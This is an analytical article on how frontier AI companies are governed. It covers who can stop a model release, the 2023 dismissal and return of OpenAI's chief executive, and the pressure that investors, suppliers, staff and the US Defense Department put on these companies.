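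Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes through a similar class of stock, but neither runs the company. The board can dismiss Pichai, and Pichai can overrule or replace Hassabis. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure and gave up in 2021. If Hassabis now wanted to hold back a model that Pichai wanted to release, he would have to persuade Pichai, the board or the founders.

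Musk has tighter control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's public offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. A company's legal form also may not last. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had dropped that status by May 2024.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who became DeepSeek's chief executive. Company records in 2025 showed that Liang controlled DeepSeek. The company has published far less about its board than its American rivals have about theirs. The Chinese state can also intervene through the law and the Communist Party without owning shares.

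| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who decides a release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The commercial board | Altman or someone he designates | The Safety and Security Committee, or the commercial board |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four; the founders' share decides the other three | The board | Not clear from the prospectus | The board |
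| Alphabet and Google DeepMind | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding a narrow majority of votes | The board can dismiss Pichai; Pichai can replace Hassabis | Managers under Pichai | Pichai or Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority of votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Managers under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or the board while he tolerates it |
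| SpaceX and xAI | Shareholders, with Musk in control | The board, which depends on Musk's votes | Managers under Musk | Musk, or the board while he tolerates it |
| DeepSeek | Its owners, with Liang in control | Liang, as controlling owner | Managers under Liang | Liang or the Chinese state |

Outsiders have much more power to enforce some of these arrangements than others. If OpenAI broke its agreement, the attorneys general could take it to court on the public's behalf. No public official can enforce Anthropic's duty to balance profit with its mission in this way. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that duty, so a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not use it to bring a case. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

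### When a safety committee objects

Suppose a company has a finished model that would earn it $5 billion. Members of a safety committee see the test results, decide the safeguards are too weak, and want to stop the release, but the chief executive disagrees.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group would first make its recommendation. Altman could then decide to release the model, but the Safety and Security Committee could order a halt without showing that the model failed the company's thresholds or persuading the commercial board. If Altman went ahead anyway, the Foundation could tell the commercial directors to stop him and replace any who refused. The new board could then dismiss him.

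The committee's weakness is that it belongs to the Foundation's board, so its members need the support of colleagues who may also sit on the commercial board and have heard Altman's case there. The public would probably not learn of a dispute. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little. If the committee never halted a release, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing wrong, won its arguments in private or given in.

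Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the Trust had appointed in April, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Their power to act alone is less certain. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

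An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, from October 2024, was more specific. It left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to share it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. That gave the directors a chance to object but did not require their approval. A company can also rewrite its framework far more easily than its charter.

Narasimhan and Liddell would therefore probably have to take their objection to the full board, which can overrule any executive under ordinary Delaware law. They would need two more votes, which the Trust's directors could supply without the founders' three. If those directors did not, the trustees could replace the ones who disagreed, but finding a new director usually takes weeks or months, and a release may be days away. The Trust can shape the board's attitude to risk over several years, but it is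 poorly suited to stopping a single launch unless its directors already agree to stop it.

If the board did stop the release, the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to reverse the decision, because they cannot remove the Trust's directors in an ordinary vote. They could try to persuade employees to help them overrule the Trust, but that would be slow and very public. Amodei would have to explain to staff who had pledged their stock to charity why the company should weaken the Trust to release a model that its own safety committee considered dangerous.

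Meta's 2025 safety framework left judgments about risk to senior decision-makers inside the company, and no body there can halt a release against Zuckerberg's wishes without risking removal. The directors have the legal authority to order a delay or even dismiss him, but he could use his votes to replace them, and the new directors could reinstate him and let the release go ahead. The best remaining option for directors or safety staff who objected would be to resign and explain why, or to alert a regulator.

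The three companies would look different if the chief executive were the one who wanted to delay a release. OpenAI's committee can halt a release but cannot force one, though a commercial board that wanted faster growth could dismiss Altman for delaying if the Foundation let it. At Anthropic, four directors could dismiss Amodei for delaying, and public shareholders who disliked a delay could do little more than sell their shares. Nobody at Meta could make Zuckerberg release a model he wanted to hold back.

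If money, rivals and the law didn't explain a delay at Meta, it would be fairly direct evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted. The same delay at OpenAI could have come from Altman or from a committee that had told him privately what it would do. Replacing Amodei at Anthropic might change less than replacing Zuckerberg or Altman, because his successor would answer to a board chosen by the Trust and the remaining founders, and those founders left OpenAI with him in 2020 because they shared a view of how to build AI.

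## What happened when boards used their powers

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and took him back five days later. The directors had full control of the company, and its investors could not vote them out. Staff and investors nevertheless got the chief executive they wanted, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter reconstruct those days from press reports, many based on unnamed sources. Several participants have since testified under oath, so some parts of the story are now much better established than others.

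### The case against Altman

The board had six members. Three of them ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were independent: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scholar at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. A majority required four votes, so if Brockman sided with Altman, the other four directors all had to agree to outvote them.

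Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to his sworn testimony in October 2025, part of which is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had been waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several people left the board in quick succession. When he raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for screenshots.

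In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared a leak. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to end them.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he admitted under oath that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He also had not contacted several other people he named, because it "didn't occur to" him, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to contact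 them.

This makes the investigation look weak, but the complaints could still be true. Murati had worked closely with Altman, and in 2026 she repeated her complaint under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

The directors also had their own grievances. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman had also briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting.

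A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot judge a model's risks if he withholds it, so at an AI company his candor is a safety issue. But directors of any company might dismiss a chief executive they could not believe. None of this testimony identifies a particular release that the four directors were trying to stop.

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call, and he resigned the same day. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the commercial company and had committed up to $13 billion, had only a few minutes' notice.

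Senior executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed, saying in effect that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these qualified.

On Saturday, Microsoft pressed privately for Altman's return while publicly supporting the new leadership. The investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for him. According to press reports at the time, Thrive had been about to buy shares from employees at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave many employees a financial reason to want him back.

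That weekend, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run the combined company. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that he didn't know which side had made the first approach. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and thought the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive of the idea than he was. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify, and the talks ended quickly. This account is one participant's memory of a confused weekend almost two years before he testified.

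On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

By the end of Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although the case against Altman had rested largely on her screenshots and his memo. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because employees could move there together.

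The 91 percent who signed the letter may include many people who did not trust Altman but preferred him to the collapse of the company. Sutskever later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A former employee named Campbell testified that she had feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety. Her testimony comes from a trial report on SarkariForms, a weak source, but her reasoning resembles Sutskever's.

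On Wednesday, November 22, the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What a private review and a public trial added

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not a full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not made dismissal necessary.

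The summary is OpenAI's own account of the investigation. Outsiders cannot check it, and it favors the company's chief executive. Farrow and Marantz reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Some board members told the reporters that doubts about the review might require another. But the summary's explanation fits what Toner later said under oath.

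She testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers attacked Altman's honesty and used testimony from people who had tried to remove Altman in 2023.

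Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not to any single cause. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also worried that the nonprofit's board was losing meaningful control of the commercial company as AI became more dangerous. After the dismissal, she said, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account of the calls is good evidence of what the board heard, but weaker evidence of what the two men said.

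Altman denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On other points, his account and his critics' compare as follows:

| Question | His critics | Altman | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he deceive colleagues and directors? | Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that he had | He disagreed and called himself honest and trustworthy | Sworn testimony on both sides |
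| What did he reply when directors accused him of deception after the dismissal? | "I can't change my personality" | He does not recall saying it | Unnamed people on the call |
| Did he fight the dismissal from the start? | He set up a "war room" at home | He was ready to accept it until others fought back | Magazine reporting, partly from interviews with him |
| Did all the later directors receive a briefing on the law firm's review? | An unnamed person called this a lie | He believed they had | Magazine interviews |

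The four witnesses agree, but they did not reach their views independently. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, and Sutskever supplied the directors'. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute, and Altman's job was at stake. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which should have made him less inclined to hurt it. He also wrote the memo before founding his company, so he could not have invented its complaints to help that company.

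On May 18, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*), calling them "untimely" (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). The court therefore never decided whom to believe or whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's claims did not require it to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

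### The ice-cream precedent

Before OpenAI, at least one other company gave directors power over investors to protect its mission. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand. These directors held nine of the 11 board seats and chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

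For two decades, the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 their objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors objected to sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law prevents a company from refusing to sell in particular places, so Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's could have ended sales in those territories only by ending them throughout Israel.

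Unilever insisted that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territories. Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed term limits that forced out the chair of the Ben & Jerry's board and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the departed directors have challenged the changes in court.

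### Guardians who do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to give in to financial pressure, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune, interpreted the events of 2023 that way. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much.

They argue that a company can reward directors for higher profits but can't reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because it has no good measure of that benefit. Investors also cannot replace guardians who choose their own successors. Nothing ensures that guardians pursue the mission well, so they may impose large costs on investors and set back the mission too, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

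Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop certain sales, and the licensee can now make those sales indefinitely. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. But Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

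Foundations and trusts control many successful companies. The Hershey Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and funds medical research and humanitarian work. Both need their companies to make money, so their missions seldom conflict with investors' interests. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, might require it to abandon a profitable model. Companies such as Patagonia and Bosch also have missions, but they have no outside investors to override.

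The difference is real, although OpenAI's foundation also gains when the company does well. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this and expect it to discourage a repeat of the board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman anytime soon. They are less confident about later decades, because nobody knows who the guardians will be. When Unilever accepted Ben & Jerry's directors in 2000, it could hardly have predicted a fight over Israel 21 years later.

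Fried and Reiter's evidence of harm to investors is weaker than the phrase "double trouble" suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it had also just released disappointing results, and a press report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement, but the headline they cite attributed this to a "GSK debacle" (a failed bid for part of a drug company) and the arrival of an activist investor.

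OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided a huge loss, and by the time of the trial the company was worth $852 billion. OpenAI had told them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because its mission came before profit. They could fairly complain that the directors had acted clumsily, but they couldn't fairly claim that anyone had promised to put investors first.

The harm to the mission is also uncertain. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, so he might have gone anyway. We don't know what Altman would have done if the board had never challenged him, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI became less safe. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors failed to stop the sales, but Fried and Reiter raise the possibility that they valued taking a public stand even if it failed.

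### Bad design or bad execution

Fried and Reiter have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not remove, and both ended in a public crisis. If half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, there would be a one-in-four chance that two chosen at random both did. The two arrangements had lasted more than 25 years combined before their crises. Fried and Reiter say guardians might work elsewhere, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

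A better board might have succeeded with the same powers. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. They could have interviewed the people named in his memo, prepared Microsoft for the news and made sure that Murati would support the decision. They could also have given employees examples of what Altman had done, rather than one vague sentence to explain the removal of a popular leader.

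But some of these mistakes came from the directors' weak position. Interviewing more people would have made a leak more likely, and Altman would have kept his job if one of the four directors had changed sides. OpenAI's structure gave the directors authority over the company but no independent source of information, so they depended on executives who worked for Altman. A larger board with its own investigators could have been slower and more thorough.

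The two boards also failed in different ways. Ben & Jerry's directors did not control the business, so Unilever could give the licensee what he needed over their objections. OpenAI's directors had that control but could not make employees stay. More legal power might have helped Ben & Jerry's board, but OpenAI's board already had as much as it could use.

### When other companies removed their founders

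Boards and investors often replace founders. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups and reported in 2008 that half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. About four in five founders who gave up the job did so under pressure. So an attempt to replace Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was not unusual in itself.

At Uber in 2017, major investors demanded that Travis Kalanick resign after a series of scandals, and he did. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but they were a small minority of the staff and the investors did not want him back. Altman kept his job without voting control, while Adam Neumann stepped down from WeWork, an office-rental company, in 2019 even though he controlled a majority of its votes. WeWork's public offering had collapsed and its largest investor had turned against him.

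The closest parallel is a 2014 dispute at the American supermarket chain Market Basket, which involved neither advanced technology nor a mission to protect humanity. Directors allied with one branch of the owning family dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other. Employees protested, deliveries stopped and customers shopped elsewhere. Within about two months, his relatives agreed to sell him their shares, and he returned to run the company.

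These famous cases are not a representative sample, since most dismissals meet no resistance and so attract little attention. Still, they suggest that legal control often matters less than whether the business can continue without the leader. At OpenAI, the main investors and nearly all the staff supported Altman, while neither Kalanick nor Neumann had the support of both groups.

Much of Altman's leverage was therefore ordinary. Employees had shares to sell, investors had money to protect, and colleagues didn't want to lose their jobs or one another. Being in AI strengthened that leverage, because a research company's main asset is a small number of highly skilled people, and Microsoft was willing to hire them together. Market Basket's cashiers and truck drivers had no comparable offer, so they had to hold out until the owners gave in.

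Toner's answer to the executives is harder to imagine at an ordinary company. A director there might accept the end of the company if its debts were hopeless, but not because humanity would be better off without it. Merging with Anthropic would also have been a strange way for an ordinary company to respond to losing its chief executive. But OpenAI had a precedent in its charter, which promised that it would stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building AGI first, and help it instead.

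Even that promise depended on an investor, Microsoft. Before Microsoft first invested in 2019, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his main demand. According to passages by Farrow and Marantz in thezvi, he later found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. Sutskever did not say in his testimony whether Microsoft's power was among the obstacles that ended the 2023 merger talks.

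The failed dismissal probably left Altman with more freedom than OpenAI's legal documents give him. In the earlier example of a model release, the leader expected to gain $2 billion from going ahead and valued his job at $4 billion. If he now thinks any dismissal is less than 50% likely to last, his expected loss is below $2 billion even if he is certain the board will dismiss him, so he releases the model.

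## Pressure from investors, suppliers, staff and government

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire the company's staff helped bring Altman back. Other outsiders without a vote can also constrain a chief executive if they can withhold something the company needs. For a frontier AI company, that is usually money, computing power, skilled people or government contracts.

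### Money that comes with conditions

Investors can make part of their funding depend on what the company does next. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the investors could ask for their money back if it did not become a more conventional for-profit business within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round. Only $10 billion was due at first, and SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

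OpenAI's leaders had planned for the restructuring to end the nonprofit's control. They dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, and completed the rest two months before SoftBank's deadline. The investors therefore influenced the timing, and the attorneys general helped decide who would control the company. Altman wanted to restructure anyway, so the deadline mostly made it expensive for him to back out.

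According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. These notes are becoming non-voting stock. Amazon also offers Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This makes it easier for Anthropic to expand, because it can borrow more as it has more capacity to pay for.

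OpenAI's shareholders cannot vote Altman out, but in April 2026 some of them questioned whether he should lead the company into a public offering at a valuation of around $850 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*. Their main concern was his private investments. He had reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a fusion company in which he is a major shareholder, and pushed for funding for a rocket maker in which he also has a stake.

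These are ordinary complaints about conflicts of interest, and nothing in the report suggests that the shareholders wanted him to take more or less care with dangerous models. Bret Taylor, whom they suggested as a replacement, publicly backed Altman, who kept the job. Altman later said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, but doubts about an AI bubble were widespread by then, so we can't infer much about the shareholders' influence from the postponement.

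Going public removed one kind of investor pressure on Anthropic and added another. The offering raised about $79 billion that Anthropic can spend as it likes, and people who buy listed shares cannot ask the company for their money back. But shareholders can sell their shares, and if the price fell, Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and its employees' shares would be worth less.

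Employees will watch that price closely. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to a year. Other staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Anthropic must now also publish quarterly results. Shortly before the offering, it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

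On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares rose 34 percent that day, so he gave up nothing by making the promise then, and the same promise after a bad quarter would be stronger evidence of his commitment.

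### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic rents most of its computing power from other companies, under contracts that run for years. Published totals for these commitments range from about $450 billion to almost $900 billion, mainly because journalists counted different things. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the deals in the October prospectus, and adding them in stages reproduces several of the published figures:

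| Commitment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts with SpaceXAI ($120.5bn), Google ($114.5bn), Amazon ($110bn), Microsoft ($44.9bn), Nscale ($44.6bn) and Lambda ($41.3bn) | $476bn | $476bn |
| Leases from Broadcom of computing equipment that uses Google's chips | $161bn | $637bn |
| AMD hardware, with no fixed dollar commitment | Over $20bn | $657bn |
| Estimated further capacity using Google's chips, for delivery in 2028–2031 | $125–150bn | $782–807bn |

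The first row matches the "at least $475 billion" in cloud purchases reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, quoted in thezvi, also covers cloud contracts but uses lower amounts for Google and Microsoft. MarketWatch and The New York Times both gave "up to $807 billion", the top of the last row. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some of this spending is conditional and may never happen.

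Two lower totals came out before the public filing. The Information estimated that the deals Anthropic signed in the eleven months to August totaled up to $517 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to an earlier confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) adds that about 80 percent of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use.

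The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which put its purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus of November 2. Nearly all of that was for computing and infrastructure. In October, it had left the total blank and mentioned some deals without describing them, which may explain why the journalists' totals were lower.

When the payments fall due and whether Anthropic can cancel them matter more for a pause than the total. Fixed payments make any loss of revenue harder to absorb, although they are not themselves a cost of pausing, because the company owes them either way. Suppose a company earns $100 million a month, spends $60 million on computing, and loses half its sales during a pause. It still makes $20 million a month if its computing bill also halves, but loses $10 million a month if the bill is fixed.

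Anthropic is exposed to this problem because many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, while most of its suppliers can insist on payment. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so it would have to rise by about half just to cover those five deals.

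Anthropic can, however, end the SpaceXAI contracts, which account for about $37 billion of the $103 billion, on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. The other four deals would cost about $66 billion a year, slightly less than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

SpaceXAI can give notice too, so Musk, who runs a competing AI company, can take away much of Anthropic's computing power at short notice. Anthropic has become more dependent on him since the spring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the payments at $1.25 billion a month in May, and later contracts raise them to about $3.1 billion a month.

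A short pause is much easier to afford. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the public offering, and $69.8 billion of its commitments was due within 12 months. If it had left every machine idle for six weeks, about $8 billion of those commitments would have come due, or 6 percent of its cash and short-term investments.

Delaying one training run wouldn't leave all of Anthropic's machines idle, because the company shares its computing power among training, research and customers. It says customers want more than it can supply. At least two-thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so a delay could free machines to serve paying customers and might even raise revenue for a while. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed training a powerful model over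 security concerns, despite these contracts.

A pause would hurt an AI company most if it lasted long enough for customers to find a better model elsewhere. A leader whose company has large fixed payments therefore has a financial reason to prefer a joint slowdown, since customers have less reason to leave if rivals slow down too. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital behind AI companies "will not let" them slow down. That claim is plausible for a year-long halt by one company but too strong for a six-week one.

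Anthropic's leaders also chose to sign these contracts. The company's minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. If Amodei later has to hurry because of the payments, that will be partly because he bet that demand would keep growing.

### Staff with shares

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. They can profit from its growth both as shareholders and as sellers of the chips and computing power it needs.

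*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, examines the influence of people and companies in this double position. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments over time. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by, for example, polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike the pollution but sells anyway, since one person's shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore pollute first, so that nobody can outbid them.

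OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from shareholders' pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they should have guarded against engineers and computing suppliers instead. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay these scarce engineers and suppliers partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" then want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company if the engineers leave or the suppliers switch off its servers.

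Shares can change how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly make the company worth $10 billion, while a risky one has an even chance of making it worth $30 billion or destroying it. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing from the higher value and could lose their job, so they prefer the cautious plan. An employee with 0.01 percent of the shares would have $1 million under the cautious plan and an average of $1.5 million under the risky one, so they prefer the risky plan unless the chance of their shares becoming worthless worries them too much.

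The main evidence for the thesis is the staff revolt of November 2023. It fits the thesis well because a share sale was pending and nearly all employees signed the protest letter, but the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to their shares. A single case chosen because it fits is a weak test, so cases in which staff with shares pushed their company to forgo profit are worth examining too.

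In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Many of the protesting employees owned Google stock, but the contract was tiny compared with Google's advertising revenue, so giving in cost the company little and barely affected the value of their shares.

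Daniel Kokotajlo had much more to lose when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

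Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested and became his to keep. Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The timing does not show that the resignation influenced him, and an essay of that length was probably already under way.

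These cases count against the idea that owning shares reliably makes employees pursue profit. They better fit a weaker version of the thesis, in which staff can move a company toward profit or away from it, but it takes far more of them to resist a major source of profit. One researcher's resignation can embarrass a company, and a threat by seven hundred to leave together can close it, but so far staff have made a threat on that scale only to bring back a chief executive.

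Resignations can also cause drift unrelated to shares. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers want a slower pace, and half of them leave in protest. Only 15 of the remaining 85, or 18 percent, now want to slow down, although nobody has changed their mind. Staff who resign over safety may therefore weaken the next internal protest, unless their departure alarms regulators or the public enough to compensate.

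The Harvard chapter proposes giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. A board that had come to care less about safety could make the goals easy, so the chapter suggests an outside body to oversee them, perhaps one like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Timing is harder to fix, because such awards usually pay out after three years and an accident might come after ten.

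It also considers bonds that a company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. These would let a start-up pay staff in cash instead of shares, but only if enough lenders were willing to lose money for the mission. OpenAI has said that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of its work, which suggests that there are too few such lenders.

### The Defense Department's demand

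Government pressure has not always favored caution. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

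The department also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The ban threatened much more revenue than the original contract, which was worth at most about 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. A contractor that uses one AI system for military work may prefer not to pay for another for its other work.

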